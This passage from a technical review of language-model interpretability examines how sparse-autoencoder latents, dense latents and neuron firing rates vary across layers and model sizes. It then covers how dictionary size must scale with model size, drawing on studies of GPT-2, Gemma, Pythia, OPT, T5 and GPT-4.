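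### Latents for single words

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched published dictionaries for latents that respond to one word and its variants, such as "Egypt" and "Egyptian". Among each latent's 20 strongest activations, they required the second-strongest to be at least 30% weaker than the strongest, and one complete word to account for at least 60% of the 20.

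In GPT-2 small, 364 latents passed, and 331 of them (91%) were in layer 0. Layer 1 had 17, and no later layer had more than four. The examples in the paper fire on 0.009% to 0.024% of tokens, and two such latents are almost never active together. This fits the expectation that early features for specific words are very sparse.

These dictionaries read the residual stream before each layer, so "layer 0" is the model's input, where the vector depends only on the token and its position. Every latent there must respond to tokens, positions or both, yet only 1.35% passed as single-word latents, so the tests are very strict. The first test compares the two strongest activations even when both are on the same word, so a latent that responds equally to every "London" fails. Dropping only the complete-word condition raises the total from 364 to 4,227. The fall after layer 0 is more informative than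 the count itself, and it coincides with a large change in the dictionaries. 86.8% of layer-0 latents had no close match in layer 1, compared with 16.0% between layers 1 and 2.

For Gemma 2 2B, Cho and colleagues report counts that vary much less across layers, with 82 single-word latents in layer 0 and between 99 and 157 in each of the next 11 layers. But they used a different detector, which compares a latent's decoder direction with the token embeddings and can select at most 1% of a layer's 16,384 latents, or about 164. Because of this cap, the counts can't show whether single-word latents are concentrated in Gemma's early layers.

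The detector may also find different things at different depths. Gemma uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score predictions, so a direction that matches a word's embedding could represent the current word or the next one. Deleting latents in the first quarter of the layers changed later layers 4 to 16 times more than deleting latents in the last quarter. Late deletions lowered the word's score 13 to 30 times more than early ones. That would make sense if early latents identify the current word and late ones help predict the next, although a late deletion also leaves fewer layers to compensate.

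### Token sequences beyond the early layers

More permissive tests detect many token-related latents in layers well past the input. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimated that 35–45% of the latents in medium-sized dictionaries for GPT-2 small mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common two-token sequences. Much of their evidence comes from layer 8 of 12, where 76% of latents responded to at least one token fed to the model on its own. Some layer-8 latents responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these seemed to represent more complex meanings.

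They attribute the large share of token latents to an imbalance in the training text, where some short sequences are more than a million times as common as others. An SAE can reduce its average error most by learning the common ones. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) adds that standard SAEs learn to rebuild the activation at each individual token, which rewards capturing surface details as well as meaning. A high share of token latents may therefore overstate how much of the network's own computation concerns single tokens.

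To separate the two, Dooms and Wilhelm gave the decoder a lookup table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary:

x̂ = Df + c + w_t,

where w_t is the vector for the current token t. It starts as the activation that the token produces with no other text before it, and training then adjusts it. The latents no longer have to reconstruct whatever is the same each time the token appears.

At layer 8, the new dictionaries matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active latents, and fewer than 5% of their latents still responded strongly to any single token. So perhaps a quarter of the usual L0 at this layer comes from latents that encode information the current token alone provides. But the comparison favours the new dictionaries, because their lookup table adds about 50,000 vectors to the 12,288 latents, and L0 doesn't count the vector used on each token.

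The table helped at every layer tested in GPT-2 small, from 5 to 11. In the 24-layer Pythia-1.4B, it reduced the damage to predictions by 41% at layer 12, 32% at layer 16 and 22% at layer 20. This suggests that the current token matters less with depth, but the Pythia dictionaries had little training. In GPT-2 small, latents in layer 10 also needed more preceding text to activate than those in layer 5.

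Other studies also find token-related latents deep in models. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes a dictionary that selects a layer for each token. For latents classed as token-level, syntactic or noise, it selected layers 3–5 in 25.5% of cases, layers 6–8 in 34.4% and layers 9–11 in 40.1%. This increase with depth conflicts with the idea that token features belong to early layers, but the comparison omits layers 0–2, where token features should be most concentrated, and the category includes noise. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined the top-ranked candidates for reasoning latents, including some from the middle layers of Gemma 3. Depending on the model, layer and text, 30% to 78% of them had more than half their total activation on 30 tokens.

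### Why vocabulary size affects the count

If position is ignored, a model has only one possible input vector per token in its vocabulary. A dictionary with one latent per token could reconstruct all of these vectors with an L0 of 1. Its mean firing frequency would be 0.002% for GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and 0.0004% for Gemma 2's 256,000. This difference comes entirely from the tokenizer, so two models of different sizes with the same vocabulary would have the same feature count and density at the input.

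Real dictionaries usually have fewer latents than the vocabulary has tokens. The GPT-2 small dictionaries that Cho and colleagues used have one latent for every two tokens, while their Gemma 2 dictionaries have one for every 16, so more tokens have to share each latent. Dooms and Wilhelm found that similar tokens share latents in smaller dictionaries, and that latents become specific to individual tokens as dictionaries grow. In GPT-2 small, Cho and colleagues found that the share of single-word latents rose from 0.8% to 1.48% when the dictionary became eight times wider, so the number of these latents grew about 15-fold.

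This complicates their finding that single-word latents become rarer in larger models, falling from 1.48% in GPT-2 small to 0.47% in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B. Vocabulary and dictionary width both change between GPT-2 and Gemma. The two Gemma models share both, but the reported figures are inconsistent. Each percentage is a model's total count divided by the width of one layer's dictionary, so the whole-model figure for Gemma 2 2B can't be smaller than its layer-0 figure. Yet the paper gives 0.47% for the whole model and 0.50% for layer 0 alone, probably because the two figures come from different detectors.

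The number of token latents can exceed the vocabulary size once attention has mixed in earlier words. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists 15 latents in a single layer-12 dictionary that respond specifically to the word "the". They may distinguish the contexts in which it appears, or they may partly duplicate one another. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, and although most never occur in text, a wider dictionary can represent more of the common ones. An early-layer count that keeps growing with dictionary width could therefore reflect token combinations rather than new abstract features.

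### Latents for particular languages

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, counted the latents that met a set definition at each layer of Llama 3.2 1B. They used one TopK dictionary for each of the 16 layers, trained on the layer's MLP outputs, with 131,072 latents (about 2.1 million across all layers) and an L0 of 32. They measured how often each latent fired in 15 languages, using 40,000 to 120,000 tokens per language.

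To qualify, a latent had to fire on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the text samples in some language. It counted as specific to that language if it fired less than half as often in every other language. For example, a latent active on 30% of Thai tokens could be Thai-specific if it were active on 10% of Hindi tokens, but would count as shared if it were active on 20%.

| Group | Number | Where most of them are |
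|---|---|---|
| Specific to one language | 540 | Middle to late layers |
| Shared by 2–8 languages | 503 in total, with the row below | Middle to late layers |
| Shared by 9–15 languages | | Early to middle layers |

Suppressing the latents specific to one language mainly worsened predictions in that language, which suggests that the model uses them. Gemma 2 2B and 9B had language-specific latents at similar depths. Andrylie and colleagues interpret the pattern as evidence that early layers convert text into a representation shared by many languages, middle layers process it, and late layers convert it back into a particular language.

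The 540 latents are only 0.026% of the total, or an average of about two per language per layer. Since 32 latents are active on each token, these 540 can't explain much of the difference in density between layers. The strict frequency rule excludes latents for rarer properties of a language, such as a particular French verb ending. A count of all language-specific latents could be far larger and vary differently across layers.

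A latent's density depends on the text used to measure it. Latents shared by nine or more languages fire on more than 5% of tokens in each of those languages, so they fire often in almost any text. A late latent for Thai may be dense in Thai text and rarely fire elsewhere, much like context neurons, which respond throughout one language or type of text. Late layers could therefore seem to have fewer dense latents on a mostly English sample than on a Thai one.

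The dictionary's training text could also affect how many latents qualify as language-specific, even with the same language model. About 74% of the documents were English, and the rest were German, French, Spanish and Italian. These five languages had fewer language-specific latents than the other ten. Andrylie and colleagues suggest that English latents may be more finely divided, so fewer of them pass the 10% threshold.

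### Latents for upcoming words

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) counts latents in Gemma 3 4B that respond to at least one noun in a test set. The number rose from about 1,500 at layer 17, halfway through the model, to 3,500 by layer 24, then stayed level. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model has begun to select the next word. However, many of the latents responded to only one noun, and some of those may have fired by chance. The number of latents that responded to at least five nouns from one category, such as animals, increased slightly after layer 15, then stayed constant until it jumped in the last layer.

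Experiments that change latents and measure the effect on predictions give a similar midpoint. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) reports that latents with a strong effect on a chosen set of output tokens appear after about half the model's depth. Together with the late language-specific latents, this result supports the idea that later layers prepare the output. It doesn't show that later layers have more features overall, because latents for the next word may replace others in a dictionary of fixed width.

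### Whether dense latents are artefacts

Dense latents are the clearest exception to the idea that features are rarely active. Researchers had suspected that they are artifacts of SAE training, which would mean they aren't evidence about the network. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* at layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They trained an SAE, identified the latents active on more than 10% of tokens, and removed the subspace spanned by those latents' directions from the activations. Then they trained a new SAE on what was left.

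The new SAE had far fewer dense latents than before, which suggests that training does not produce them regardless of the activations. As a control, the researchers removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents and retrained, and dense latents still appeared. They found the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents stabilized early in training, so training for longer did not remove them.

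So dense latents depend on something in the network's activations. But the control matched only the number of latents removed, so removing the dense subspace may have taken away much more of the activation's variance. The experiment also doesn't show that the subspace must produce dense latents. The frequency penalty in Gemma Scope 2 eliminated latents with frequencies above 10%, so a dictionary can divide this information differently. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

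Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE latent can't be negative, so it takes two latents to represent a quantity that can vary either way, such as earlier or later in a sentence. A direction used on every token could appear as two latents that each fire on about half of the tokens. Counting latents would then give twice the actual number of dense directions and make each seem active half as often.

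*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) offers a less favourable explanation for such pairs in GPT-2 small. The less frequent latent was uninterpretable in several pairs, and the paper conjectures that it only cancels the other latent's unwanted activations. Both explanations could be right for different pairs. Sun and colleagues found middle-layer pairs in which each latent had its own effect on the generated text.

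### What dense latents do at each depth

Sun and colleagues classified dense latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for every layer of Gemma 2 2B. They used a separate automatic test for each kind, such as a correlation with the distance from the last full stop.

| Kind of dense latent | What it tracks or affects | Where it is found |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
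| Sentence and paragraph position | Distance from the last full stop or line break | Mainly before layer 10 |
| Context position | Distance from the start of the text | Throughout |
| Context-binding | Which of the text's current topics is active | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | How certain the prediction is, for some of them | Last layers |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | Dense only in the last layer |

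It makes sense for position latents to be dense, because every token has a position. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports similar latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The densest was active on about 40% of tokens and was stronger later in the text. The next densest was active on about 35% and was stronger towards the start.

Context-binding latents are harder to reconcile with the idea that a feature always means the same thing. A pair at layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When the researchers strengthened one side of such a pair, the model's continuation often moved towards the topic that side had tracked in that text. A language model judging the continuations against examples from the same text found 2–5% unclear, compared with 53–80% when the examples came from other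 texts. The latents may work like registers that hold whatever topic is current, though they could also represent a very abstract property that nobody has identified. If they are registers, counting each as one feature misses the many topics it can hold.

Nullspace latents use directions that barely affect any token's score directly. They can still change the prediction because Gemma rescales the final vector by its length before computing the scores. A large component in one of these directions makes the rest of the vector smaller after rescaling, which brings the scores closer together and makes the prediction less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed one pair of these latents, predictions became more certain, and the effect was much weaker when they held the rescaling fixed. Other nullspace latents had little effect on certainty, so their function remains unclear.

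Alphabet latents raise or lower the scores of many tokens with the same first letter. Layer 25 had 114 of these latents, but only 21 were dense. The one for T fired on 16% of tokens, while one for tokens beginning with "Br" fired on 0.6%. Broad groups like these can help the last layer narrow down the next token.

### Where dense latents are most common

The share of dense latents in Gemma 2 2B was stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rose in the last two layers. Layers 0 to 4 had occasional spikes in the share of latents with densities just above 5% or 10%, largely from meaningful-word latents, but no spikes at densities above 20% or 30%. The directions of the densest latents also changed with depth. They were similar within layers 0 to 4 and within layers 10 to 22, and the last few layers differed from both groups.

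The late rise in dense latents can be compatible with the BERT result, where the last layers had the fewest active features, because a layer can have more dense latents and still have fewer active features in total. The models also differ, since the late dense latents in Gemma have clear roles in predicting the next token, which BERT doesn't do. Because the profile comes from one dictionary per layer, a higher L0 in the last dictionaries could also have contributed to the rise.

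Dense latents make up a larger share of the active latents than of the dictionary. At layer 25, the 21 dense alphabet latents were 20% of all dense latents, which implies about 105 dense latents, or 0.6% of a dictionary of 16,384. Each dense latent fires on more than 10% of tokens, so the average token activates more than ten of them. With an L0 of 100, that is over a tenth of the active latents, and it would be about a fifth if dense latents fired on 20% of tokens on average.

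The dense latents' share of the reconstruction could be quite different, because it also depends on how strongly they activate, and Sun and colleagues don't report that share. One pair closely matched the direction of greatest variance in the activations and probably contributes disproportionately to the reconstruction. The other dense latents overlapped little with even the top five such directions. Fewer than half of the dense latents fit any of the identified kinds, so the shift from position and word type to output control describes only the latents that the researchers could explain.

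## Probes and neuron firing rates across layers and model sizes

What an SAE shows about a layer depends on the SAE's width and L0. Researchers can avoid both settings by studying the network's own neurons, either testing how many neurons it takes to detect a particular feature or counting how often neurons fire. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used the first method in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They found that early layers combine several neurons to detect a pair of words, while some middle-layer neurons appear to respond to a single feature, such as French text. Firing rates give less consistent results. Early layers have high rates in one family of models and low rates in another, and studies disagree about whether larger models are sparser.

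### How sparse probing works

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a labelled property of the text, such as whether it is in French, from a model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues used k-sparse probes, which can use only k of the neurons in one MLP:

ẑ = 1 if w · a + b > 0, with at most k non-zero entries in w.

Here a is the vector of neuron activations, and ẑ = 1 means the probe predicts the property is present. If a probe with k = 1 works well, a single neuron is enough to detect the feature. If accuracy keeps improving up to k = 50, many neurons carry information about it.

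Finding the best k neurons is hard because an MLP with 2,048 neurons has 1.4 billion possible sets of three. To avoid testing every set, the researchers usually trained a probe on 256 neurons, kept those with the largest weights, retrained, and repeated this until one neuron remained. They scored the probes on text held back from training, using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of detections that are right) and recall (the share of true cases detected) and has a maximum of 1.

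"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, from 70 million parameters (12,288 neurons) to 6.9 billion (524,288 neurons). The features included parts of speech, programming languages and the occupations of named people.

"Sparse" here means something different from low feature density. A feature that one neuron can detect has a sparse representation even if the feature is active on half of all tokens.

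A probe may need several neurons even without superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for the names of athletes in different sports, so a probe for "athlete" would need several of them even if each responded to only one sport.

### Word pairs in the early layers

The evidence for superposition in early layers comes from 21 word pairs, such as "social security", that mean something different from their separate words. Each probe had to distinguish the pair from text that contained only one of the two words. Many individual neurons did this almost perfectly, but on a much wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. For example, one neuron in layer 1 of Pythia-70M responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

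Several such neurons can together still identify a phrase. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that each fired on "social security" as well as other things. The sum of their activations separated this phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data.

As a simplified example, suppose each of the three neurons fires on "social security" and on a random 1,000 of a million other phrases. An unrelated phrase has a one-in-a-billion chance of triggering all three, so they probably all fire only on "social security". Word pairs suit this scheme because only one pair can end at each token, so two of these features are never active together.

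Early layers appear to use superposition most, judging by their neurons' weights and biases. Neurons in an idealised network that detects many word pairs with few neurons have large input weights and strongly negative biases. In the Pythia models, neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers fit this description much better than later ones. This evidence is indirect because it doesn't count features and large weights could have other causes.

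### Context neurons in the middle layers

Some features of whole passages seem to each have a dedicated neuron. Gurnee and colleagues probed for the language of European Parliament proceedings, the programming language of source files, and the collection a text came from. They found what they called context neurons, mostly in the middle layers, which fire throughout one kind of text and rarely elsewhere. One of these, in layer 6 of the 16-layer Pythia-1B, fired on the keyword "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages.

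A French feature is active on nearly every token of a French text, so it would often interfere with other features that shared its neuron. This may be why it has a neuron to itself, as dense, important features did in the toy networks.

It is hard to prove that a neuron responds to only one feature. The French neuron also fired on French names in text written in other languages. Another neuron seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 score above 0.95, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section titles, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to affect the score. A probe could miss other rare features in the same way.

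The difference between early and middle layers could also come from the kind of feature as much as from depth, because the evidence for early layers comes from word pairs and the evidence for middle layers comes from properties of whole texts.

### Deleting one context neuron

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the models use these neurons by ablating one, which means setting it to zero on every token. Ablating a French neuron raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% on average in Pythia-70M, but by only 0.2% in Pythia-6.9B.

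The larger model may use more neurons for French, so that each matters less. Pythia-6.9B has 43 times as many neurons as Pythia-70M, and ablating a French neuron has an effect 40 times smaller. This is roughly the ratio we would expect if the number of French neurons grew in proportion to the total and their combined effect stayed the same. But the comparison uses only one neuron per model, so the close match may be a coincidence. The additional French neurons could be near-copies of one another or detect narrower features, such as French legal text.

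The larger model may instead have a similar French neuron but depend on it less. The surrounding words also reveal the language, so attention or later MLPs could supply the missing information. Lad and colleagues found that models usually keep most of their accuracy after losing a whole layer, so a large model can probably compensate for the loss of one neuron. Gurnee and colleagues also ablated single neurons linked to people's gender or occupation, which had little effect on the models' ability to classify those people. They suggested that the models had either computed the fact earlier or stored it redundantly.

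Ablating many French neurons at once would help distinguish between the two readings. If ablating 40 of them in Pythia-6.9B raised the loss by about 8%, the first reading would be more likely. If the loss barely changed, other parts of the model must be supplying the information.

Neither reading shows that features are less dense in larger models. Copies of a neuron add no features, and a model that depends less on a neuron may still have the same feature at the same density. Density would fall if the larger model replaced one broad French feature with several narrower ones, since each would be active less often.

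### Neurons per feature in larger models

Gurnee and colleagues found that larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, but the trend varied by feature. Programming languages and facts about people needed fewer neurons in larger models. The number needed for parts of speech and word pairs changed little, and some simple properties of the text needed the fewest neurons in the smallest models.

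The researchers propose two mechanisms. First, if models learn the most useful features first, even small models will have features for parts of speech, while features for rarer facts will get their own neurons only in larger models. Second, a larger model may split a broad feature. For example, it may replace one neuron for words in capital letters with separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code, and shouting on the internet. A probe for capital letters would then need more neurons, although each new feature is rarer than the old one. The representation would therefore appear less sparse when measured with probes, even as feature density falls.

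Part of the average trend may arise because larger models have more neurons to search. Each MLP has 16,384 neurons in Pythia-6.9B and 2,048 in Pythia-70M, so there are eight times as many chances per layer to find a neuron that matches a label.

Not every property had a sparse representation. Probes for false statements kept improving as they used more neurons, up to about 1,024, where they reached 90% accuracy in the best layer. The researchers think these probes detected a general reaction to unexpected text rather than falsehood.

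### Why a neuron's firing rate is not a feature's

Because early neurons respond to many phrases, how often they fire doesn't show how often each feature is active. Suppose a neuron responds to 30 independent features, each active on 0.1% of tokens. The neuron stays off only when all 30 are absent, so it fires on

1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3%

of tokens, about 30 times as often as any of the features. Treating this neuron as a single feature would make the density 30 times too high and the feature count 30 times too low.

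A neuron's firing rate can also underestimate how often a feature is active. If ten neurons each respond to French in a different kind of text, each neuron fires less often than the French feature is active.

The same problem affects whole layers. Suppose a layer has N neurons, k features are active on a token, and each feature activates s neurons. If few of these neurons overlap, then

active neurons ≈ k × s, and average firing rate ≈ ks/N.

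The total number of features doesn't appear in either expression. The table shows three possible layers, each with 3,000 neurons and an average firing rate of about 3%.

| Total features | Neurons per feature | Density of each feature | Active features | Active neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 3% | 90 | 90 |
| 30,000 | 1 | 0.3% | 90 | 89 |
| 30,000 | 3 | 0.1% | 30 | 89 |

Feature density varies 30-fold between these layers, and the number of active features varies threefold. A count of firing neurons couldn't tell them apart.

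### Firing rates by layer

In models that use ReLU, a neuron fires whenever its output isn't exactly zero. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, counted non-zero outputs in T5, a Google model that fills in missing stretches of text. T5-Base has 12 layers that process the input and 12 that generate the output, and each layer has 3,072 neurons. On average, 2.7% of a layer's neurons (about 83) fired on a token. The layer averages ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%, and the first few and last few layers had higher rates than those in between.

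This is the opposite of the pattern Deng and colleagues found for BERT, where the middle layers had the most active features. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the number of firing neurons also depends on how many neurons each feature uses. For example, an early layer with 20 active features and ten neurons per feature would have about 200 firing neurons, while a middle layer with 60 active features and one neuron per feature would have only 60.

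Low firing rates alone don't show that a network has learned sparse features. About half the neurons in a ReLU network fire before training. When Li and colleagues trained image classifiers on random labels, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer fired. They suggest that training itself pushes activations down.

The early layers had the lowest firing rates in OPT, a family of next-token models from Meta that also uses ReLU. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) recorded which neurons fired in models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Many neurons in the first half of the network never fired. In the layers with the most of these silent neurons, the remaining neurons also fired least often.

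Some neurons in the early layers are token detectors. A neuron counted as one if it responded to no more than five tokens, it fired at least 95% of the time when one of them appeared, and at least 95% of its firing occurred on those tokens. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 token detectors, which together covered over 10,000 tokens. No layer covered more than about 1,500, so different layers mostly detected different tokens.

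More than 80% of the token detectors also wrote to the residual stream in a direction opposed to the token they detected. The model therefore seems to remove some information about the current token in the early layers, so not every early feature adds to the number active later.

Voita and colleagues think that neurons in early layers fire sparsely because each represents few concepts. Tokens and short phrases are few enough for many to have their own neurons, whereas later layers must represent a much larger range of meanings. Gurnee and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that early layers use the most superposition.

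Both could be partly right if a layer has dedicated neurons for common tokens and shared neurons for the far more numerous word pairs. The models also differ in size. Token detectors were most common in the largest OPT models, which are bigger than any Pythia model Gurnee and colleagues studied. But if early layers were short of neurons, we wouldn't expect so many to be unused.

### Dead neurons

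In some layers of OPT-66B, more than 70% of neurons did not fire once in over 20 million tokens of varied text. Researchers call such neurons dead, although some may respond to inputs too rare to appear in the sample. If a neuron responds only to a phrase that occurs once per 100 million tokens on average, it has an 82% chance of never firing in 20 million.

Other neurons may have stopped working during training. When a ReLU outputs zero, it passes no gradient back to the neuron's input weights, so the prediction loss can't update those weights if the neuron never fires. *Stochastic activations* (2025) describes a ReLU model with 1.5 billion parameters in which 94.8% of activations were exactly zero. A large share of the weight vectors feeding the ReLU were less than a thousandth of the average length. Neurons with such small weights would hardly respond to any input, however rare.

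The number of dead neurons also depends on the architecture, so a high share of them doesn't show that a layer has few features. Voita and colleagues found none in OPT-350M, the only OPT model that normalises activations after each sublayer rather than before it. Li and colleagues found that every neuron in the first layer of T5-Base fired at least occasionally over 409,600 tokens, and the other layers looked similar.

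Dead neurons also make average firing rates harder to compare. If 70% of a layer's neurons are dead and the rest fire on 5% of tokens, the average is 1.5%, the same as in a layer where every neuron fires on 1.5% of tokens.

### Whether larger models are sparser

The T5 and OPT studies both found lower firing rates in larger models. In a 32-layer T5, many middle layers had fewer than 1% of their neurons active, while no layer of the shallower models fell below 1%. When Li and colleagues widened only the MLPs, the percentage of active neurons fell but their number rose. In OPT, larger models had more dead neurons, and the remaining neurons fired less often.

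*Sparsing Law* (Luo, Song and colleagues, 2024) found that model size had little effect on neuron firing rates. The study trained ReLU and SiLU models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, and a ReLU model of 2.4 billion. SiLU is a smooth alternative to ReLU that rarely gives exact zeros.

To compare the two functions, they ignored the neurons that contributed least to each layer's output and raised the cutoff until the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 1%. They counted the remaining neurons as active. In a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, this method gave 61% fewer active neurons than counting every non-zero output.

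The share of active neurons changed during training, so Luo and colleagues fitted a curve to it and estimated the value it would approach with unlimited training text.

| Parameters | Active neurons, ReLU | Active neurons, SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 6.1% | 40.9% |
| 0.2 billion | 6.7% | 39.0% |
| 0.4 billion | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| 0.8 billion | 7.2% | 38.3% |
| 1.2 billion | 7.8% | 38.2% |
| 2.4 billion | 6.5% | Not trained |

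Model shape may explain part of the disagreement. Luo and colleagues kept the ratio of width to depth roughly constant as their models grew. When they varied that ratio at 0.1 billion parameters, deeper and narrower models were sparser, up to a point. The T5 experiments added layers without adding width, which changed shape as well as size, so the two studies may agree about depth.

Training length also affects the comparison, because larger models approached their final values more slowly. According to the fitted curves, the smallest ReLU model would have 6.7% of its neurons active after 100 billion tokens, and the 1.2-billion-parameter model would have 9.2%. Training every size on the same amount of text would therefore make larger ReLU models look denser. This bias can't explain the OPT result, in which larger models were sparser.

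OPT also extends to 66 billion parameters, so a trend could begin above the sizes that Luo and colleagues tested. A lower firing rate across the whole model could also come from only some layers. In their ReLU and SiLU models, the distribution of firing rates was similar across sizes in the middle layer but differed in the first and last layers.

If the percentage of neurons that fire stays constant, more neurons fire in a larger model. If N doubles at the same firing rate, k × s must double too. The number of active features would then double if each feature used the same number of neurons, and would more than double if features used fewer neurons, as Gurnee and colleagues found on average. In the wider T5 models, the number of firing neurons grew more slowly than the width of the MLP, so the firing rate fell even though more neurons fired. The number of active features per token can therefore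 rise while the firing rate falls.

### Models without ReLU

Most recent language models have replaced ReLU. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely used alternative is SwiGLU, found in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral:

MLP(x) = (xW_up ⊙ SiLU(xW_gate)) W_down,

where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is close to zero for large negative inputs, but in *Stochastic activations*, the model that used it had practically no exact zeros.

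A few recent models use squared ReLU, which keeps ReLU's exact zeros. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that 82% of activations were zero in a transformer with 162 million parameters and 92.7% in Nemotron-H, which has 8 billion. Size may not explain the difference, because Nemotron-H combines attention with Mamba layers.

In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured how many activations they could remove from models whose activations contain no exact zeros. In each MLP, they kept the largest activations until these made up a fraction p of the total absolute activation, and set the rest to zero. With p = 0.75 and activations of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the rule keeps the first two, for a sparsity of 50%. They then lowered p to find the critical sparsity, the highest sparsity at which a model kept at least 99% of its original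 accuracy.

Critical sparsity tended to rise with model size in the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, although size alone didn't determine it. The SiLU models in *Sparsing Law* also became sparser with size, but only by 2.7 percentage points over a twelvefold increase.

The pattern across layers was less clear. Qwen3-30B-A3B divides each MLP into 128 smaller networks called experts and uses eight of them on each token. Its average critical sparsity was fairly stable across layers. LLaDA-8B starts from hidden tokens and fills them in over several steps. On a coding test, its critical sparsity was highest in the earliest and latest layers and slightly lower in the middle. This resembles the BERT result and is the reverse of the firing rates in T5.

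Critical sparsity also depends on the task. In LLaDA-8B, it ranged from 51% on a pronoun-resolution test to 83% on questions about everyday physical situations. Averaging across tasks may therefore obscure large differences in how many neurons a model needs.

These results have the same two possible explanations as the ablation of the French neuron. A larger model may tolerate more deletions because fewer of its features are active on each token, or because it has more redundant neurons. Szatkowski and colleagues also found that the activations of larger models effectively use a smaller share of the available independent directions, which they interpret as greater redundancy. If they are right, larger models could have higher critical sparsity even if their feature density were unchanged.

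## How dictionary size must grow with model size

At a fixed number of active latents, larger language models need wider dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. OpenAI researchers found this in the GPT-4 family in 2024. Larger models may have more features, more features active on each token, or both, and this result doesn't show which. Even for one layer of one model, the width needed for a given error isn't a feature count, because using several latents for one feature can also lower the error.

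### The scaling law for GPT-4

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes how error depends on dictionary size at one layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the model. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with different numbers of latents, n, and active latents, k. They measured error as FVU and fitted the results with

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

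For a fixed k, the part that contains n is a power law. It falls in proportion to n^(−a), where

a = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k.

The rest of the formula is a floor, which depends on k but stays the same however wide the dictionary is.

| Latents | Active latents | Error that width reduces | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 32 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 1,048,576 | 32 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
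| 16,777,216 | 32 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 128 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 | 128 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

These values assume natural logarithms, which give an exponent of 0.181 at k = 50, the figure Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) quote for GPT-4 in *The Geometric Wall*. Base-10 logarithms would give 0.088.

Widening a dictionary reduces error slowly. A dictionary 128 times wider has only about 30% less error, whether k is 32 or 128. Halving the reducible part of the error takes about 71 times as many latents at k = 32 and 23 times as many at k = 128. Increasing k, the number of active latents, reduces error far more. According to the formula, a dictionary with 430,000 latents and 128 active would have the same error as one with 16.8 million latents and 32 active.

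The values in the bottom row for each k are extrapolations. The researchers trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, but they lacked the computing power to train it to convergence and left it out of the converged series. The formula also applies only when k is small compared with the number of dimensions. All the training texts were 64 tokens long, and Lieberum and colleagues found that error rises with position in the text, so longer texts could give different constants.

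Even the largest dictionary left out a lot of the information GPT-4 uses. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on the usual measure of recovered loss, which again shows that a high score on this measure can accompany a large drop in performance.

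### The error that remains

At 16.8 million latents and k = 32, the floor makes up two-thirds of the predicted error. The researchers hadn't expected to need a floor, but adding one substantially improved the fit.

The floor is what these dictionaries seem to approach at widths someone might train, but it isn't a proven limit on every possible dictionary. The true curve could start to fall again at much larger widths. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* points out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct any activation with a single active latent, because it could have a latent for every direction, though such a dictionary would be useless for finding features.

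One suggested cause is unstructured noise in the activations. Zaher and colleagues describe the supporting experiment, in which OpenAI's researchers trained dictionaries on random Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions. The exponent was 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for activations of the same dimension from GPT-2 small. Halving the error takes 14 times as many latents at an exponent of 0.26 and about 33 million times as many at 0.04. If part of an activation behaves like this noise, that part's contribution to the error will look constant over any realistic range of widths.

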